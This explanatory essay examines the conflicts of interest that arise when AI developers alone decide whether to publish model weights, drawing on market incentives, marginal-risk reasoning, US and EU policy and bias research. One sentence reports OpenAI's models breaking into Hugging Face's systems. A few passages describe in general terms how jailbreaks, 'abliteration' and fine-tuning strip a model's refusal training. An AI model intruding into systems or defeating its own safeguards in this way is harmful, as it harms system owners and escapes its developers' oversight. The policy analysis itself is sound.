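# Conflicts of interest when AI developers alone decide whether to release their model weights

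## What does it mean for a developer to decide alone?

An AI developer that has finished training a large model has to choose how other people can use it. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. In most cases the company makes this choice by itself, without needing a regulator's approval. It stands to gain or lose either way. Keeping the weights secret can bring in subscription money, while publishing them can attract users, recruits and influence over the industry. Most of the people whom a release would help, or whom its misuse would hurt, work outside the company and have no say.

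### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using billions of stored values called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are random at the start of training. The developer's software feeds in a passage, measures how far the prediction missed, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the miss smaller. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weight files and the modest amount of code that runs them has the model.

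An open-weight release is the publication of these files for anyone to download, whatever the licence and however secret the training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the more familiar label, "open source", often overstates what a developer has shared, because nobody outside can rebuild the model from scratch without the data and the training code. The weights matter most for risk, since access to them lets someone repurpose the model. Open-weight models vary widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others.

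A downloader can run the model on private hardware, with no account and no record of requests at the developer's end. Meta designed Muse Glimmer, which it published in August 2026, to run on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, according to Business Standard; the biggest models need rented computing power. A downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means repeating the training procedure on a much smaller set of examples of the downloader's own choosing. The result could be anything from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack, write Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

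With a closed model, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its chosen hosts control. The developer can filter users' requests and the model's replies, log them, and ban accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes such an arrangement for one of the company's closed models. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days and watches for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or staging a request so that the model's safeguards fail. It also conceded that probably no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A closed model's safeguards can therefore still fail, but the developer has a chance to notice the failure and fix it.

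These controls hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Business Standard reported that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

### Why nobody can undo a release

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer. A company that had published the weights could not have obeyed the order, because people in many countries would already have had copies and could have passed them on.

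People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A model refuses harmful requests mostly because the developer trained it to do so late in its development, and the effects of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else. Further training can undo them. A cheaper method, "abliteration", involves finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights so that the pattern can no longer form. Özcan and colleagues report thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, hundreds of them made from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, anyone willing to rent the computing power can get a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, without its guardrails.

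Those counts measure availability, not harm. Security researchers use the stripped versions to look for vulnerabilities, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They also cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

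The developer cannot see what people do with copies of the weights. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the old files still work and nobody has to switch. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Meta forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Engineers are working on weights that resist tampering and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge before release, although critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or can be undone by a determined user.

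Wrongly publishing weights is therefore harder to correct than wrongly withholding them, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones. Withholding them by mistake still deprives the public of whatever good they would have done in the meantime.

### Conflict of interest

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the standard account of conflicts of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article for doctors and medical researchers. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is what the judgment ought to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study. The secondary interest is usually money, though Thompson also mentioned prestige, power and loyalty to family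 and friends. He objected to these interests only when they weighed more than they should in a decision that has another purpose.

In decisions about releasing weights, the primary interest is public welfare, which includes both the benefits and the harms of a release. The secondary interests are the developer's revenue, competitive position and reputation, and its leaders' attachment to a cause.

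Thompson defines a conflict of interest by a person's situation, so a doctor who owns a share in the laboratory to which she sends her patients has one even if every test she orders is necessary. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of her judgments the money has influenced, so sensible rules address her circumstances rather than her motives. Saying that OpenAI or Meta has a conflict of interest over its weights therefore does not accuse either company of bad faith or show that it decided wrongly. The same applies to arguments about policy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help users develop biological weapons. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*,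 Anthropic earns its revenue from closed models, and open ones broaden the demand for Nvidia's chips. Both men recommend what suits their companies, but either could still be right.

Developers themselves treat the release of weights as partly a judgment about other people's safety. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing, and released it only after retraining the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions and studying the results. A company that runs such a test has taken on the question of what is safe for the public. Its decision therefore differs from a shoemaker's decision about price, which involves no conflict of interest because nobody expects the price to serve anyone but the shoemaker. Thompson thought a conflict more serious the more discretion the decision-maker has and the less anyone can hold them to account. A developer that decides alone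 has a lot of discretion and little accountability.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not pose "substantially" greater danger than other existing models. This is a claim about marginal risk, which is the harm to expect if a model is released minus the harm to expect if it isn't, given the models and other tools that already exist. If a search engine and last year's open models already give a would-be attacker the same help, the difference is close to zero, even if the new model's answers look alarming on their own.

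Closed developers make the same argument when it helps them. Anthropic objected to the June order, arguing in part that the jailbreak at issue had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, since withholding a model prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. But a developer can easily get it wrong or skew it, because the result depends on a baseline that the developer picks. Özcan and colleagues call the gpt-oss comparison a moving target, because each new model on the market changes what counts as already possible. The developer also makes the comparison on the day of release, while the weights remain in circulation for years, during which other people may find better ways to use them.

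### Who can stop a release today

No US federal rule requires a developer to get approval before publishing weights. The closest thing to a review is voluntary. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

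Open-weight models are exempt even from the government's safety tests. On 4 August officials went through the testing rules with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, and told developers that the government would not test open-weight models, according to two sources in CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The White House has kept the framework secret, so all of this comes from unnamed people, though their accounts agree.

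The administration gave no public reason for the exemption. Tech Brew suggested two, one of which is that a safety review achieves little when anyone who downloads the model can strip out its safeguards. That seems to me to be an argument against the exemption.

Because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, a test can change the outcome only before release, and testers could examine the model with its safeguards already removed. The other suggested reason, that the administration wants American companies to build more open models and compete with cheap Chinese ones, is more plausible. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said the government is interested in American open models.

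Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that adding open-weight models later was under consideration. A leap in capability could bring exempt models under review, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that drew on the American press.

By late November 2026 there was no sign that this had happened. Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules there, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 24 November a White House official described the administration's policy on open-weight models as "strong support", and The Straits Times still listed the exemption among the steps the administration had taken in their favour. The new restrictions under discussion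 concerned Chinese models. The position could still change, because the task force's 120 days run until mid-February 2027 and it has commissioned a report that will cover "model control and accountability".

The government does have a blunter power, export controls, which it used on Anthropic in June. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One lets the government put interim export controls on emerging technologies, and the other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The models had not previously been under any export restriction, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented. The Commerce Department terminated the order on 30 June, according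 to Digital Policy Alert.

This power probably does not extend to weights already in public hands. With some exceptions, US export rules do not apply to unclassified software or technology that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to the regulation's text in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.7*. An order that reached the developer before the upload might be different, since the weights would not yet be public. The Commerce Department wrote a control specifically for model weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It applied to certain advanced closed-weight models, and four months later the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

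The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get approval before publishing weights. Under the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, both open and closed developers should take technical safety measures before release, and open developers should focus on safeguards, documentation and warnings to users because they cannot easily monitor misuse afterwards.

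For now, the developer decides alone. Often that will do no harm, because a company and the public can want the same thing. Neither gains, for example, if a model causes a widely publicized disaster. The difficulty arises when their interests differ, so the questions are when that happens and whether anything, such as reputation, liability law, customers or the company's own board, corrects for it.

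## What does a developer gain by releasing weights, or by keeping them?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its chance to charge for the model. Other firms can download the weights and sell access to the model, and because they didn't pay to train it, they can charge little more than the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes this happening with Chinese models, which Amazon and Microsoft offer on their clouds in competition with specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks. A developer that releases a model anyway usually expects to gain in some other way.

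### Giving the model away to sell something else

Two products are complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. A company that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper, and may pay to make that happen. The programmer Joel Spolsky described this tactic in a 2002 essay on the software industry. IBM, for example, committed about $1 billion in 2001 to Linux, a free operating system, and made its money on the servers and consulting that went with it.

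AI models and the chips that run them are complements. Suppose a hospital would pay up to $100,000 a year for software that summarises patient records, and the computing would cost $60,000. If a developer charges another $50,000 for its model, the hospital won't buy, and the chipmaker loses the sale too. If the model is free, the hospital spends $60,000 on computing.

Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models run on, plans to spend $26 billion over five years on building open-weight models, according to a securities filing covered in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. That is about $5 billion a year, while Nvidia's data centre business took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’*. Huang told investors on a call in August that "nearly all open models run on NVIDIA", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. Hours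 later, Nvidia announced its $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia Says AI Agents Are Draining Its Chip Supply* reported.

Open models also give Nvidia some protection as several of its largest customers design their own chips. The Daily Upside argues that when businesses stop paying for closed models, they have more to spend on hardware, and the closed developers have less capital for their chip projects. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers if the big labs stop buying its chips.

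Nvidia designs its open models around its own hardware. According to Nvidia, the two larger models in its Nemotron 3 family use a compact four-bit number format on its Blackwell chips. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* points out that the more developers build on models tuned for Nvidia's chips, the more of those chips they will want.

This tactic works best for a company that dominates the complement. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service, according to IT168's *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of an InfoWorld article. But other cloud companies can host Qwen too, so Alibaba captures only part of the demand it creates. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips to most of the hosts. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, can also afford to give models away.

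A widely used model can also become a technical standard. Programmers write tools for it and hosting firms adjust their systems to it, which makes its developer's next model easier to adopt. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* argues that the country whose models developers prefer could shape the technical standards of AI and the businesses around it. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese labs hold that position now because developers who want a model to modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. The labs could lose it, since changing models usually takes much less work than changing operating systems. Meta's Llama models were the usual starting point in 2023 but lost their place within about two years.

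### Releasing from behind

A developer gives up less income by releasing a model's weights when few people would have paid for the model. A developer that trails the leaders can't charge their prices, but a free download can still win it users and put pressure on the leaders' prices. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model approached the performance of the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot kept some control over the income from the model. Its licence requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate separate terms, IT168 reports.

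Meta followed in October with Muse Spark Open, a downloadable version of a model it had kept closed since April. The Indian Express called this an attempt to regain lost ground, and noted that Kimi K3 and two other Chinese models still scored higher on a coding test. IT168 expects that companies that open their models to catch up may close them again once they lead. If so, a release is better evidence of a company's place in the market than of whether the model is safe to publish.

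Releases can also help a company hire, since researchers like other people to use and build on their work. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that having others follow its innovations gave technical staff a sense of achievement, and that openness made a company culturally attractive. It is hard to know how much this matters, since Anthropic and OpenAI attract plenty of well-known researchers while keeping their strongest models closed.

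Sometimes a release embarrasses a competitor. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left years earlier, sued the company on 29 February 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its promise to develop AI openly for the benefit of humanity. On 11 March he announced that his company xAI would publish its Grok model. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March under a licence that allows commercial use, so Musk could point to his own company as the open one.

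xAI gave up little with the release. It published the raw model, without the further training that had turned it into a chatbot, and on 28 March it announced a better replacement, Grok-1.5, whose weights it kept. The dates alone don't establish that Musk meant to hurt OpenAI. He may have believed what he said about openness, or wanted programmers to notice xAI, a newcomer.

### What a developer protects by withholding

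Closed developers have a large income to protect. By August 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which signed the industry letter described below and has its own reasons to call this concentration a risk. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* argues that investors who paid to train closed models want a return, and won't get one if the product is free.

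Open models already cut into this income. Revolut, a European digital bank, reduced its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open models over the next year. These customers have to weigh the lower price against any loss of quality, but they would not have to if Anthropic published its best model.

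Withholding weights also keeps a developer's methods from competitors. Weight files and the code that runs them reveal a model's size and internal structure, which OpenAI declined to disclose for GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report cited competition and safety. Both favoured secrecy, so outsiders could not tell how much each had counted.

Releasing the weights would also help competitors copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A closed developer can limit how much each customer extracts and ban suspicious accounts. A competitor with the weights could generate as much text as it liked on its own machines. It could also see the probability the model gave to every possible next fragment of text, which is more informative than the text alone. The Manhattan Institute says that fear of distillation is partly why leading labs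 don't publish even their older models. Keeping the weights secret protects them only partly, though. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling its closed Claude models on an industrial scale.

### How Mistral's choices changed

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, has faced most of these incentives. It released its first model that September, free for any use, when it had no customers to lose and needed programmers to notice it. By February 2024 it had a model good enough to sell, Mistral Large, so it kept the weights private and offered access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. That July, it let anyone download the successor, Mistral Large 2, for research, but businesses had to buy a licence. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 free for commercial use, while continuing to sell hosting, custom work and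 access to other models.

By then, free Chinese models had made it harder to charge for a closed model that wasn't among the very best. Mistral was also selling to European companies and governments that wanted to run AI on their own machines, and open weights appealed to these customers. These commercial changes probably explain much of the pattern.

Mistral withheld a weaker model in 2024 and published a stronger one in 2025, so risk doesn't explain its decisions in any simple way. Other companies had released comparable models in the meantime. Mistral could argue that this lowered the marginal risk of publishing, and it may have, but it also reduced what Mistral could earn by withholding.

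### A formal model of the choice

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats part of this trade-off as a game with two players. The "generalist" has built a general-purpose model, which the "specialist" may fine-tune for a particular use, such as reading X-rays. Before they begin, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for a developer that falls short. The penalty represents the cost of complying with rules that exempt open-source models, such as some documentation duties in the EU's AI Act.

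The players first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses a level of openness between 0, at which nobody else gets the model, and 1, at which every component is public without restrictions. Finally the specialist decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it. Revenue equals the model's final performance, and the generalist's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p

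- ω is the openness of the model.
- α₀ is its performance before the specialist works on it, and α₁ its performance afterwards.
- δ is the generalist's agreed share of the revenue, which it can collect only to the extent that the model is closed.
- ε is the indirect gain from openness, which the paper treats as reputation.
- α₀ω is the cost of preparing and documenting a release, including managing its safety risks.
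- c is the cost of running the model, which falls on the generalist if the model is closed and on the specialist if it is open.
- p is the penalty, which the generalist pays only if ω is below the regulator's threshold, θ.

The specialist keeps the rest of the revenue and pays its share of the running costs, plus (α₁ − α₀)²/ω for its improvements. Each further improvement costs more than the last, and every improvement costs more on a less open model.

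Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, first working out how much the specialist would improve the model at each level of openness, and then which level earns the generalist the most. Without regulation, the generalist tends to close a strong model because it can already charge for it. It has more reason to open a weak model, which may need the specialist's improvements before it is worth much.

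With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a fixed revenue split, whether the generalist earns more from a fully open or a fully closed model depends on the model's initial performance. Fully opening the model leads the specialist to add 0.45 to its performance. If performance starts at 0.1, the generalist earns 0.175 with an open model and 0.04 with a closed one. If it starts at 1, the generalist loses 0.275 with an open model and earns 0.4 with a closed one.

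The paper's data on real models fit this pattern. In June 2024, Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The open DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.2% six months later. But the data contain mistakes, such as listing Google's Gemma 2 as closed although Google published its weights. Concern about dangerous capabilities could also explain the pattern, since it would lead a developer to keep its strongest models closed.

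Regulation changes the choice only if the penalty is large enough for the threshold. According to the paper's third proposition, the generalist keeps the model closed as long as the penalty is no higher than:

p* = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

A stricter threshold raises p*, because the developer has to give up more paid revenue to meet it, while a larger reputational gain lowers p*. If the threshold is strict and the penalty modest, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which leaves both players worse off. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, the developer may not offer the model at all.

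Regulation can also benefit both players. In the paper's worked example, a model starts with a performance of 0.1, the generalist keeps it almost completely closed, and each player's payoff is about 0.048. When the regulator introduces an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model to 0.6, the specialist raises its performance to 0.275, and their payoffs rise to 0.0575 and 0.109.

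However, the example contradicts the formula. With the example's own values, the formula gives a p* of about 0.195, so a penalty of 0.05 should have changed nothing. They disagree because the derivation assumes the model reaches the same final performance whether it is open or closed, whereas in the game the specialist hardly improves a closed model. With this corrected, a penalty of about 0.035 is enough. The formula therefore greatly overstates this developer's reluctance to open its model.

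The game leaves out competing developers and harm to the public. It assumes that openness is generally good, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a real regulator would have to consider safety. It also counts only reputation as an indirect gain. If ε included chip sales, it would be higher for Nvidia than for most developers. In the illustration above, full release beats full closure for models with a starting performance of up to 0.25 when ε is 0.5, and up to about 1.1 when ε is 1. A company that sells enough other products alongside its models therefore has reason to release even quite strong ones.

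### Who signed the July 2026 letter

After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distilling American models. The industry replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories at its launch, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 by 2 August.

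The letter argues that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single provider. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace, but says defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. None of the signatories promises to publish a model, but they ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

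Most of the main signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models. Microsoft, which coordinated the letter, and Amazon both rent out computing power and host open models. They also profit from closed models, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Mistral sells services around models that anyone can download. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, wants a choice of cheap models, and its president told Forlini that the Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

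Meta's models were mostly closed when it signed. Fast Company Middle East said Meta's support required little of it, and wrongly predicted that the Muse Spark models would stay closed for some time. Meta released Muse Spark Open less than three months later. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also signed. xAI has tended to publish older models while selling newer ones, and restrictions on releases would end that option.

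Google's and OpenAI's decisions to sign are harder to explain, because both companies depend on selling access to closed models. Google also runs a cloud business and publishes smaller models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI had recently needed to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, and had seen the June order take Anthropic's models off the market. Signing also required little of OpenAI, since it could still keep its best weights private.

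The argument about defenders has some support, since Hugging Face had relied on an open-weight model that same month. But the 235 signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because so many of the companies would profit from the policy they recommend.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that refused to sign. Critics saw this as self-interested, because restrictions on open models would remove the cheaper alternative that companies such as Revolut had found. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means turning government rules to a company's own advantage. According to Kahn, the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet and that would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's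 Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks has also said Anthropic lobbies to hamstring its Chinese competitors.

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for an end to sales of powerful chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In August he added that the rules Anthropic supports often exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

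Kahn agrees with Amodei on the general point. He writes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

The exemptions address the complaint about start-ups better than the complaint about open models. Limits on chips and distillation would mainly restrict Chinese labs, which publish many of the strongest open models. The same safety tests could also be harder for open developers to pass, because a closed developer could rely on filters and account bans, while an open developer would have to show that its model was safe without them. This added burden would be reasonable if strong open models are more dangerous, but otherwise it would protect closed developers for no good reason.

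Amodei wrote that testing should settle this question. Cybernews reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has since said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", so the company seems to have already decided the answer.

Income from closed models can't fully explain Anthropic's position, however. As Axios points out, Google and OpenAI rely on the same business, yet they signed the letter. Companies can also gain by preventing regulation. That August, open-weight models were exempted from government safety tests. The exemption spared signatories such as Nvidia and Meta a check on their own releases, whether or not the letter contributed to it.

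The table shows which choice each kind of business favours if the developer considers only its own earnings.

| Main business | What publishing weights does to earnings | Choice it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to a leading model | Lets other firms sell the same model for little more than the cost of computing | Withhold | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Selling chips | Increases demand for computing | Release, and encourage others to release | Nvidia |
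| Renting out cloud computing | Brings in customers, though competing clouds can host the model too | Release | Alibaba |
| Selling both cloud computing and a leading model | Helps the cloud business but undercuts the model | Release smaller models and withhold the best | Google |
| Advertising | Gives up little existing income | Release, especially when behind | Meta |
| Selling a model that trails the leaders | Wins users who would not have paid | Release, with paid terms for large hosts | Moonshot AI |
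| Selling hosting, custom work and some paid models | Attracts customers for the services but loses some licence income | Mixed, changing with the competition | Mistral |

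## Can a sincere belief in openness or in caution bias the decision?

Income alone can't explain why Anthropic refused to sign the July letter when its closest competitors signed, but its leaders' beliefs might. Many people in AI have strong views about whether to share powerful technology or control it, and some would keep those views even if they lost money as a result. Such a conviction can be a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, since he didn't limit the term to money. It becomes one when someone bases a decision about a particular model on loyalty to a cause, regardless of that model's test results.

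Having a prior view isn't in itself a bias. Suppose one executive is 95% sure that a new model is safe to publish and another is 50% sure. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the first executive should now be 83% sure and the second 20%. They still disagree, but both have treated the evidence fairly. The first is biased if she explains the result away and stays at 95%. Her colleagues may not notice, because her explanation could be plausible and she probably believes it.

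### What LeCun, Liang and Anthropic believe

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who spent twelve years at Meta and was its chief AI scientist, sees openness as protection against concentrated power. In 2023 he warned that if regulation wiped out open-source AI, a few companies would "control people's entire digital diet", as DailyAI reported. He made the same case at a United Nations conference in 2026, according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He argued that AI assistants will soon supply most of what people read and hear, and that because every assistant is biased, people need a choice of assistants just as they need a varied press. He called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the fifteenth-century printing press.

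Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek sees openness as part of how a research group should behave. In the 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called it "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing earned the company respect. He also doubted that secrecy works for long, since OpenAI's closed models hadn't stopped others from catching up. When asked whether DeepSeek would follow OpenAI and Mistral in closing its models, he said it would not.

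Anthropic treats restriction as a responsibility. In his July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His best-case example was Operation Warp Speed, the US crash programme for Covid vaccines. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* explains that he therefore rejects the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Even so, he wants pre-release tests to settle the matter.

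Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes these positions as competing theories of danger. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Both dangers could be real, and their relative size could differ from one model to the next.

Some arguments for openness or caution ignore what a particular model can do. LeCun's comparison with the printing press applies equally to a model that can help make a virus and to one that can't. Princen of Anthropic makes the same mistake in favor of caution when he says open weights carry more risk "by definition". LeCun also argues more specifically that instructions for a bioweapon are fairly easy to get and that the hard part is building one. This argument is more useful because a developer can test whether a particular model helps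 with the laboratory work.

Liang has gone furthest in deciding ahead of the evidence. In May 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself, according to 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. His statement covers models that DeepSeek hasn't built yet, whose abilities nobody knows. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on the leaked minutes, reports that the dangers of more advanced AI never came up in the nearly four-hour meeting.

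### Experiments on self-serving judgment

People with a stake in a question can read the same evidence differently without meaning to. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues tested this in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), using a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. They paired students as plaintiff and defendant and had both read the same file of testimony, police reports and maps. Each student then privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming close, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. The pairs then bargained for real money, and if they couldn't agree, the judge's figure decided the payment.

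The plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants', and their figures for a fair settlement were about $17,700 higher. The students had a reason to guess accurately and nothing to gain by exaggerating, because their opponents never saw their answers.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a later experiment in which some students learned their roles only after they had read the file and made their estimates. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, the two estimates of the judge's award differed by about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. The bias therefore arose largely while the students were reading, as they gave more weight to whatever helped their own side.

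Telling students about the bias beforehand didn't reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but didn't apply the warning to themselves. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, cutting the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700 and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. On average, teachers in the districts the unions chose earned about $700 a year more than teachers in the districts the boards chose. Some presidents may have answered tactically, which the students had no reason to do. But a developer measuring marginal risk faces a similar task, because it has to choose what to compare its model with.

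The results carry over only partly to executives deciding on a release. The students had held their roles for minutes and had a few dollars at stake, whereas an executive may have a career, shares and friendships at stake, so the bias could well be stronger. Experience doesn't seem to remove it, since other researchers have found similar errors among lawyers and judges. But some questions about a model have a definite answer, unlike the question of what settlement is fair. If beginners succeed at a dangerous task three times as often with the model's help, it's hard to read the result as reassuring. Bias can more easily affect the decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

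A release committee also lacks an opponent. Each student plaintiff faced a defendant who had interpreted the same file in the opposite way, so their disagreement exposed the bias. Colleagues at one company mostly share the same interests and often the same beliefs, so they may all be biased in the same direction and take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

The students' roles gave them a financial interest, so these experiments don't directly test conviction. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested it directly by giving Stanford students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Although neither group stood to earn anything from the answer, each found the study that agreed with it more convincing and criticised the other study's methods.

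### Non-profits that publish their models

Non-profit groups with no product to sell have published weights. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's closed GPT-3. They released GPT-J, with six billion weights, in 2021 and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. The Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, shares more than most companies do. When it released its OLMo model in 2024, it also published the training data and code so that other researchers could study how the model had learned.

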